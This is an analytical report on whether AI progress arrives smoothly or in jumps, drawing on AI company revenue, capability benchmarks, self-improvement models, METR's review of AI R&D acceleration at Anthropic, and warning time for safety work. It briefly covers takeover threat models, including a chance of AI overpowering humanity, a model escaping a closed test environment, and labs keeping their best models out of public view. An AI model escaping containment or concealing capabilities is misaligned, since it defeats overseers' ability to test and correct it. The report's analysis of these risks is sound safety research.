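Anthropic's accounts show the same burst and slowdown. In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Revenue in the third quarter alone was $17 billion. But quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*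 (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI grew more slowly from a larger base. Its run rate passed $40 billion in August 2026, about twice the level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Growth was uneven. OpenAI's finance chief told staff that July added more recurring revenue than the whole second quarter, according to 赵's *OpenAI年化收入提速*. Managers credited a new model, a new agent for office work and Codex. A product release can therefore make a company's sales jump for a month even if the underlying technology improved gradually.

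In the earlier example of two technologies, firms paid for research by reinvesting their sales revenue. Anthropic relied much more on investors, and its sales mattered mainly because they persuaded investors to pay for the next models. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion from investors, about four times its revenue for the first half of the year. In the last quarter of 2025 it had earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $11.6 billion in revenue, spent $5.6 billion on computing, and made its first quarterly operating profit. It returned to an operating loss in the third quarter.

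Investors and suppliers are now betting on future sales. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. That half averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its October run rate. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on buildings and equipment in the September quarter, though it had forecast more than $50 billion. This spending resembles the surge expected before a payoff threshold, even though the products already sell.

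### How fast capability rose

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. The jump ahead of the trend was smaller than that, because some time had passed since the last record. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new score.

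METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) timed skilled people on tasks that mostly involved software, then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For the best models, this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached roughly an hour in early 2025.

A year later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours. At the old rate that was 27 months of progress in 12, a lead of 15 months. Progress had already sped up by then, however. Against a doubling time of about four months, which fits the more recent models better, the lead is only around four months. METR's range for the estimate ran from 6 to 98 hours because it had too few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Even the small lead may therefore be an error of measurement. (In November 2026 METR also estimated that progress at Anthropic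 had roughly doubled in pace.)

| Measure | Earlier trend | Lead over trend | Multiple of trend value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of three coding tools, early 2026 | 2.6-fold a year | About 18 months | 4 |
| Anthropic's run rate, late May 2026 | Ninefold a year | 4 months | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of October 2026 | Ninefold a year | 2 months | 1.4 |
| METR task length, February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | 15 months | 4 |
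| Epoch Capabilities Index, November 2026 | 14 points a year | Under 4 months | – |

None of these leads comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but hardly anything in AI could. If sales were expected to grow ninefold each year, Anthropic's would have to be about 3.5 billion times the expected figure to be ten years ahead. But a measure that reaches four times its expected value within a year can still catch people unprepared.

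Revenue and capability both rose without a break, but the two curves cannot easily be combined into a payoff curve. A point on Epoch's index has no natural meaning outside the index, and a different mix of tests could stretch one part of the scale and compress another. Task length in hours is easier to interpret, but a model that can do a ten-hour task is not necessarily worth ten times as much as one that can do a one-hour task.

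### Reliability as a payoff threshold

An agent completes a long task by taking many steps in a row, and a single uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. If every step has the same chance of success and mistakes are independent, then:

chance of completing the task = (chance of completing one step)^(number of steps)

A 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. For a 100-step task, the same per-step rates give success rates of 0.6%, 37% and 90%.

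This can create a payoff threshold even when the reliability of each step improves smoothly. Suppose a completed 20-step task is worth $100 to a firm, and an unnoticed failure costs it $300. Even if the agent were free, the firm would gain from using it only if the task succeeded more than 75% of the time, which requires about 98.6% reliability per step.

A human reviewer lowers the threshold. If the reviewer charges $20 a task and catches every failure, the firm loses only that $20 when the agent fails. The agent is worth using once its success rate on each step reaches about 92.3%.

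| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Average gain per task without review | Average gain per task with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | None | None |
| 95% | 36% | None | $16 |
| 99% | 82% | $27 | $62 |
| 99.9% | 98% | $92 | $78 |

With review, the agent attracts customers earlier and its value rises less steeply. The firm does better without the reviewer only when the agent is very reliable.

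Checking the work in stages helps too. If somebody checks an agent that is 95% reliable at each step after every five steps and has it repeat any faulty stage, it needs about 26 steps on average to finish the 20-step task. If somebody checks only at the end and the agent must start again after a failure, it needs about 56. People can also give the agent only the parts of a job that it does well.

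Programming suits this arrangement because automated tests can check much of the code with little effort. An agent can run the tests and correct its own mistakes, so its errors do less damage than the formula implies. This may be one reason coding tools earned so much before they were fully reliable. In practice, however, reviewers miss some errors, and a long program can take a lot of time to check.

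The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. In METR's results, the model that completed one-hour tasks half the time reached 80% success only on 15-minute tasks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), which is that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. This model's success rate would then halve with every additional hour. Requiring 80% success would limit it to tasks of about 19 minutes, close to METR's result, and requiring 99% would limit it to tasks of less than a minute. A customer who can easily check the work could therefore start using AI for a task years before a customer who needs it to be right almost every time.

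### "Emergent" abilities

The same arithmetic was central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family could hardly do three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then they improved sharply.

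In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring caused many of these jumps. If a test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is right, a steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden improvement in arithmetic. When they gave partial credit, much of the abruptness disappeared. In a large set of tests, over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined appeared under just two strict ways of scoring.

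This explains the jumps, but they still matter to customers. An accountant has little use for a sum with one wrong digit, so the payoff may follow the strict score more closely than the smooth score. The practical question is whether developers can predict the strict score.

Developers and researchers can sometimes predict a model's abilities from weaker models. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which could be predicted from weaker models.

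Developers can see from a smooth training curve that a model is improving, but they cannot always tell which tasks it will soon be able to do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly during training, dropped below a certain level. This was true even when the tests gave partial credit. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that simple trends fitted task scores closely in only 39% of the cases it examined.

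### Driver assistance and driverless taxis

Cars show that one field can have both kinds of payoff. Since the 1990s, carmakers have sold driver assistance in small steps, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. The driver remains responsible and reviews what the system does, so even a system that needs frequent help is worth something. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies cameras and chips for these systems, increased its yearly sales from $144 million in 2014 to $2.08 billion in 2023, an average of about 35% a year. Sales fell in 2024 as carmakers used up parts they had already bought.

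A driverless taxi must work without that reviewer. If a person must sit behind the wheel, the company pays for both a driver and the expensive equipment. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. An attentive driver might need to correct it about once a year, but a fleet of driverless taxis covering a million miles a week would make 100 such mistakes in that week.

Google started its driverless car project in 2009 and had spent about $1.1 billion on it by the end of 2015, according to a figure that emerged in a lawsuit. The project became Waymo, which began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with a safety driver on board. In early 2020 it was giving only 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, and that October it opened a fully driverless service to the public.

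The cars had improved considerably during these years with almost no income from passengers. In California, Waymo's test cars drove an average of 1,244 miles between interventions by a safety driver in 2015 and 29,945 miles in 2020. The measure is imperfect because companies decide which interventions to report and where to test. Still, it suggests that patient investors can pay for steady progress while a technology is below its payoff threshold, as public funders did for fusion.

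Many investors gave up before they reached the threshold. Bloomberg reported a McKinsey estimate that the industry had spent about $100 billion by 2022. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, that year. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise before it abandoned driverless taxis in December 2024.

Waymo kept going and raised another $16 billion in February 2026. By November it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). That is at least 250 times the number in early 2020. If the average fare were $20, the rides would bring in about $520 million a year, which is still little compared with the investment.

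Waymo made the threshold for driverless service easier to reach by starting in places with easy roads and good weather that it had mapped in detail. Once it could serve one district without drivers, it could add others gradually. It still doesn't need to drive on every road to offer rides. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to serve city streets.

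Like driver assistance, language models have mostly been sold before they were highly reliable, because a person can check a draft or a piece of code before using it. Agents that work for days without supervision are closer to driverless taxis, because customers may not trust them with such work until they are highly reliable. Developers can sell supervised versions in the meantime.

### What sales figures leave out

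Yudkowsky's worry about competition was reasonable, because prices can fall while products improve. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The company also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If customers pay 40% less per task, they must buy 67% more tasks to keep revenue the same, so an improvement could reduce a company's sales.

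Subsidies have the opposite effect. For a long time, Cursor spent more to provide its service than it charged, so investors paid part of its customers' bills. Some of those customers might have bought much less at full price. Anthropic also gives many people free access and counts the computing they use as a marketing expense.

Revenue also depends on how quickly customers adopt a product. The number of customers who paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Existing business customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year before. Some of this growth came from better models, but some would have come anyway as firms found more uses for the models they already had. Delays in adoption can make a sudden advance look gradual, or make sales surge long after the advance that caused them.

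Adding up different companies' revenues can count the same money twice. In its early years, Cursor reportedly provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, so that revenue included part of what programmers paid Cursor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft now resell almost half of what Anthropic sells. Anthropic and OpenAI may also calculate run rates differently, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

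Finally, sales measure what customers paid, which may be more or less than they gained. Only 37% of companies in McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and the share had not risen. Some of the rest may be spending on experiments that never pay off. Others may save time without turning it into profit, or pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. If too many companies conclude that they are getting nothing in return, AI revenue could fall even while the models improve.

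## When the payoff is faster AI research

A developer can profit from a model it never sells by using it to build the next one. Suppose the developer could use its computers for a month either to serve customers, earning $100 million, or to do research that would finish the next model a month sooner. If the next model will bring in an extra $300 million a month, the research is worth three times as much as the sales. As models get better at research, developers have more reason to give their own staff priority over customers.

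In the earlier example of two technologies, better capability raised revenue, and revenue paid for research. Here, better capability speeds up research directly. The developer still needs money for chips, but it can come from investors instead of customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers already finance most of their spending with outside investment. A developer could therefore hold back its best model for as long as investors trusted it to sell something better later. Investors might see each improvement in private demonstrations, but the public would not.

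In one sign of this shift, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models in-house had grown a hundredfold in six months. Developers still have good reasons to sell their models, because otherwise a rival could take their customers. The payoff from research use is also incremental, since a model that saves each researcher an hour a week is already useful. But there is no public record of prices and sales for these gains.

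### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson published a detailed model of this process in 2023, while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It measures AI progress by effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute doubles even with the same chips.

Davidson defines takeoff as the time between two levels of ability. At the lower level, AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and at the upper level it could do all of them. He defines the levels by what AI could do rather than what it is used for, because firms may take years to adopt it. His best guess is that the upper level needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the lower one.

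One way partial automation speeds up progress is by attracting money. AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson estimated that the world was spending only about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research, so investors would have reason to spend far more on chips, training and staff.

AI also does some of the research. If it takes over 20% of the tasks and people move to the other 80%, the work goes 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.8). Davidson estimates a speedup of about 1.3 times, or about 1.8 times if AI can do 40% of the tasks. Faster research yields better algorithms and chips, which let AI take over more tasks. In his simulations, this feedback shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

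If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the length of takeoff is:

years = log(10,000) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Davidson expects growth of more than fivefold a year during this period, and possibly a hundredfold. Fivefold growth would close the gap in 5.7 years, and hundredfold growth would close it in 2 years. His middle estimate is about three years, which would require roughly 22-fold growth a year. The table gives his probabilities, assuming that AI reaches the upper level by 2100.

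| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Automating AI research takes longer by this measure because Davidson expects it to start earlier. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it will probably be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding it up.

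Even without a discontinuity, Davidson gives a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. The gap between AI that can do the easiest fifth of tasks and AI that can do them all is the most uncertain part of his estimate. The modest difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains suggests the gap could be small, but it could also be large, because computers are much better at some tasks than others.

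Davidson also considered what would happen if developers preferred improving their models to selling them. He gave about a 15% chance that AI could overpower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy. One reason he did not go higher was that other companies could specialise in useful products even if the leading developers held back.

### When improvement feeds on itself

In Davidson's model, budgets and chip supplies keep growing. A stricter test is whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with a fixed supply of chips. In the simplest case, AI does all the research and works twice as fast whenever its software becomes twice as good. Each improvement makes the AI faster, but it also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones.

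Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the acceleration fades. When r is 2, for example, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work, but research is twice as fast, so it takes only 71% of the time. When r is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much work, so it takes twice as long even though research is twice as fast.

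| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |
| Total | 34 | 60 | 372 |

Software becomes 32 times better in under three years when r is 2 and in 31 years in the other case, although the first year is identical. If r stayed at 2 forever, each doubling would take less time than the last, and quality would become infinite after 41 months. Something would stop it before then, probably a shortage of chips, data or good ideas.

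Values of r near 1 are hard to tell apart. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 11 months when r is 1.1 and about 13 when r is 0.9. Progress can also stay fast while r is below 1 if companies keep adding chips and staff.

### What later models changed

In 2025 Davidson, by then at the research organisation Forethought, and Daniel Eth studied whether software progress could accelerate without more chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this and other studies of past software progress suggest that earlier discoveries do not make later ones easy enough for that alone to sustain an acceleration, so AI must also contribute more to research as it improves.

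Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere have paid more attention to the time and chips that experiments take. An AI may think of a new training method in a minute, but testing it can occupy thousands of chips for days. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments and other work used the rest. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, making the other half ten times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster. The speedup is larger if faster thinking also lets researchers choose better experiments and run fewer of them. A 2025 attempt to estimate how far labour can replace chips was inconclusive.

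The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also distinguishes faster researchers from faster progress. Its model implies that researchers must work about 8 times as fast to double overall progress, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The post's own guess is about 5 times. Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain in productivity and thought that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold. Because these estimates are so far apart, it is hard to infer the pace of progress from a survey of how much AI helps researchers.

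Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in one calculation, based on Epoch AI's capability index. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency. On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Progress accelerates by itself only if those points at least double research productivity, which requires each point to raise productivity by at least about 15%.

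They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would make research only about one and a half times as productive, which is too little to sustain an acceleration. But the gain per point has been rising. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. In one estimate they list, algorithms improve tenfold a year. With the other figures unchanged, this lowers the threshold to about 7%, which AI would already have passed. Faster growth in research effort would raise it again.

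An acceleration could also be narrow or brief. AI might become much better at optimising programs, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at other work. Or it might improve only part of the training process. If two necessary steps each account for half the cost, making one a hundred times cheaper cuts the total by just under half. In a summary for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

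### The comparison with a chain reaction

People often compare this threshold with nuclear criticality. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the comparison precise with a reproduction number:

reproduction number = share of the gain that reaches the next model × boost to research from better AI ÷ rate at which research gets harder

If the multiplier from one improvement to the next is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effects shrink. The multiplier describes the whole research process, including the staff, so it can rise above 1 without AI reaching any particular level of intelligence. Adding chips or researchers can speed up progress without changing the multiplier.

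Christiano answers the comparison in his 2018 essay by arguing that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. The mathematics of chain reactions partly supports him. If each improvement causes another half as large, and so on, the total effect is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or twice the original improvement. If each is 0.9 times as large as the last, the total is ten times the original. AI would therefore noticeably amplify its developers' work before it reached the threshold where each improvement causes another equally large one. Physicists used the same effect in 1942 to predict when the first nuclear reactor would become critical, by measuring how strongly the unfinished pile multiplied neutrons.

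An AI development cycle is also much slower than a generation of a bomb's chain reaction, taking months rather than about a hundred-millionth of a second. Burtsev shows that even unlimited research staff could not multiply an improvement by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a six-month cycle, an improvement therefore takes at least three and a half years to double if the reproduction number is 1.1, or about ten months if it is 1.5. Progress may therefore look ordinary at first after the number passes 1, and increasing difficulty may later bring it back below 1.

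Sharing can push an industry over the threshold even if no single developer has crossed it. Suppose each of two developers has a reproduction number of 0.7, and each improvement at one also causes an improvement 0.4 times as large at the other. Their combined reproduction number is then 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect an earlier, weaker stage, but it doesn't establish how long that stage lasts. If the number rises from 0.5 to 1.5 within two development cycles, mediocre self-improvement will come first and still leave little time to respond. The weaker stage also helps outsiders only if they can see it.

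### Inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5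 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A year at double the old pace puts a metric only one year ahead of its trend, so this is a change of speed rather than a large discontinuity.

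METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old pace instead of 2 times. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

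Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore use the published scores to debate the estimated pace, but they have to take METR's account of the causes largely on trust.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If each used to supply half the progress and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

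Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' work must speed up four to nine times for algorithms to improve two to three times faster. Several months of faster research have used up the easier ideas, so Cotra suggests the work may now be about ten times faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because both figures are rough and people often misjudge how much AI helps them.

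### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

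According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below 2, with the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, but possibly above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

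METR (2026) had raised a related objection in its May review of Anthropic's February report. It said the company's argument did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automated research. Davidson's model describes this possibility.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A few days earlier, on reading METR's report, Cotra had judged that the company had already met the threshold. The policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Such a threshold can prompt precautions before the acceleration is certain, but outsiders cannot easily check an expectation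 based on unreleased models.

### Steady private progress and public jumps

The public usually sees a model some time after its developer does. If private progress is steady, a constant delay turns it into a staircase but does not put any release ahead of trend. A jump appears when the delay shrinks:

public jump in years = old delay − new delay

Suppose a company's best private model gains 15 points a year. The company releases one model six months after finishing it, and a year later releases another that it finished one month earlier. The public sees 17 months of progress in 12, a gain of about 21 points instead of 15, and the new model appears five months ahead of trend, even though private progress was steady. If private progress becomes twice as fast, a six-month delay hides as much improvement as a year's delay did before.

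Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first offered only to selected organisations, looked like such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the company's graph that Mythos Preview gained about 8 points over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the old rate of about 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months. Anthropic's own trend line, with a break at Opus 4.6, implies more than eight months of progress in those two months.

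Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI* [recursive self-improvement] *in 2027*, points out that someone who knew only the released models could see one step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. When METR added scores from internal models, the step became part of a steady acceleration, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The delay in release may not explain the whole step, because Mythos may have been a larger kind of model than Opus. If so, some of the jump also happened inside the company.

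In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an unreleased model, called Model 2, more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report came out in mid-August but assessed models as of mid-July, so even this disclosure was about a month out of date.

Well-informed outsiders can misjudge the pace as a result. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes to report how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. It also plans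 to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. If developers also published when they finished each model, anyone could calculate the delay before its release and estimate how much of a public jump came from secrecy.

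## How much warning safety work can expect

Warning time is the time between the first recognised sign of a dangerous capability and the arrival of that capability. Smooth progress makes it likely that some sign will come first, but the number of months depends on how early people recognise it and how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles at a steady pace:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ level at the first sign)

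Suppose people recognise a warning sign when a capability is at one eighth of the dangerous level, so three doublings remain. If it doubles every four months, which is roughly the recent pace for the length of task that AI can complete, they have 12 months. A twofold speedup, like the one METR estimated at Anthropic, would leave them 6 months.

| How capability grows | Length of the three doublings | Warning time | Time left after a six-month response |
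|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 4, 4 and 4 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Doubles every two months | 2, 2 and 2 months | 6 months | None |
| Each doubling takes half as long as the last | 4, 2 and 1 months | 7 months | 1 month |

The warning times assume somebody recognises the sign at once. The last column allows two months to notice it, one to agree on a response and three to carry it out. Outsiders have less time than developers because they usually see a model some months after it is finished.

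When progress accelerates, it is easy to overestimate how much time is left. In the last row, the first doubling takes four months. Someone who then assumes each later doubling will take as long expects another eight months but has only three. An earlier sign also adds more warning when progress accelerates. A sign at one sixteenth of the dangerous level would add four months of warning in the first row but eight in the last, because the previous doubling took eight months there.

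The least certain number in the calculation is the dangerous level, which nobody knows in advance. If danger begins at a quarter of the assumed level, two of the three doublings disappear, and the warning time falls from 12 months to 4.

### Revenue, output, tests and incidents

Christiano's test of a gradual takeoff uses world output. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that output is a late and poor sign. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI could cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return, but the two might result from different abilities and follow after different delays.

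To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design new products, build factories and robots, and compete with established firms. An AI might gain political or military power with much less work. Kokotajlo imagines a system that costs $1 million a day to run. It would be far too expensive to use in place of ordinary workers, but a political faction could afford it. Governments might also keep their best systems secret, so technology that could speed up growth would never reach the market.

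Kokotajlo's historical example is the European empires. By 1700 they controlled most of the Americas and the world's oceans, yet world output was apparently still on its old trend. A critic replied that growth had already become unusual by then. By the critic's figures, world population grew by about 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700, twice the rate of the previous five centuries, and Britain's grew by 0.39%. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his view less than he had thought, and that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better sign than the world's. He claims only that output is loosely connected with danger, not that it will always come last.

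The size of the world economy adds to the delay. Anthropic and OpenAI recently had a combined run rate of about $120 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world output. If their sales grew tenfold in a year, the increase would be only about 1% of output, and economists could mistake it for an ordinary good year.

Revenue responds sooner, but only to abilities that customers buy. Share prices can move even earlier because investors try to look ahead, though they too are mostly judging future profits. Tests and incidents can reveal abilities that no customer pays for.

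| Sign | When it usually appears | Would it work without a market? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | After wide adoption | No | Large, slow-moving total |
| Revenue | After a product goes on sale | No | Misses abilities that nobody buys |
| Test results | Before release, if developers test early | Yes | Testers must think of the right test |
| Incidents | When a model first causes trouble | Yes | Rare, and people may overlook or misread them |

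No customer would pay for a model's ability to escape from a closed test environment, so sales would not reveal it, but tests and records of what the model does inside the company could. The measurements of internal research that Anthropic has proposed to publish would also help. All this evidence depends on access to the developer.

### Plans that rely on continuity

Developers have built safety plans on the expectation of smooth progress. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. It does not assume that they rise smoothly over calendar time. If AI takes over more of the research, effort could grow so quickly that capabilities jump within weeks while still rising smoothly relative to these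 inputs.

Suppose a developer tests its models every time these inputs double. It will run three tests during a tenfold increase, however long the increase takes. The tests will be three to four months apart if the increase takes a year, but only about nine days apart if it takes a month. This kind of continuity therefore guarantees developers a number of chances to test, but not any particular amount of time to act on the results.

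Shah and colleagues can tolerate some sudden improvements, as long as a model doesn't go from being incapable of a task to doing it reliably in one step. These improvements should also be rare enough for developers to deal with each one, and narrow enough that other weaknesses still limit what the model can do.

Shah and colleagues have reasonable evidence for expecting this. One study they cite predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the model's computing power. Another predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, but with errors of up to 20 points. That is a wide margin for a safety plan, since a score forecast at 50% could turn out to be 30% or 70%. On individual tasks, they found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90%. The two they describe both involved roughly ten times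 more training compute.

If capabilities improve continuously, Google DeepMind can prepare for the next few increases in scale instead of for arbitrarily powerful AI. Shah and colleagues still want protections that developers can put in place quickly at any time, because powerful AI could arrive soon. They would have to rethink the plan if a new paradigm replaced today's methods, a possibility that worries Byrnes.

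OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive at a single moment. It at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it thought then that safety lessons came from treating weak systems with outsized caution. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in about March 2025, instead describes the first AGI as one step in a long series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, OpenAI reasons, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore releases models in stages and studies how people use them.

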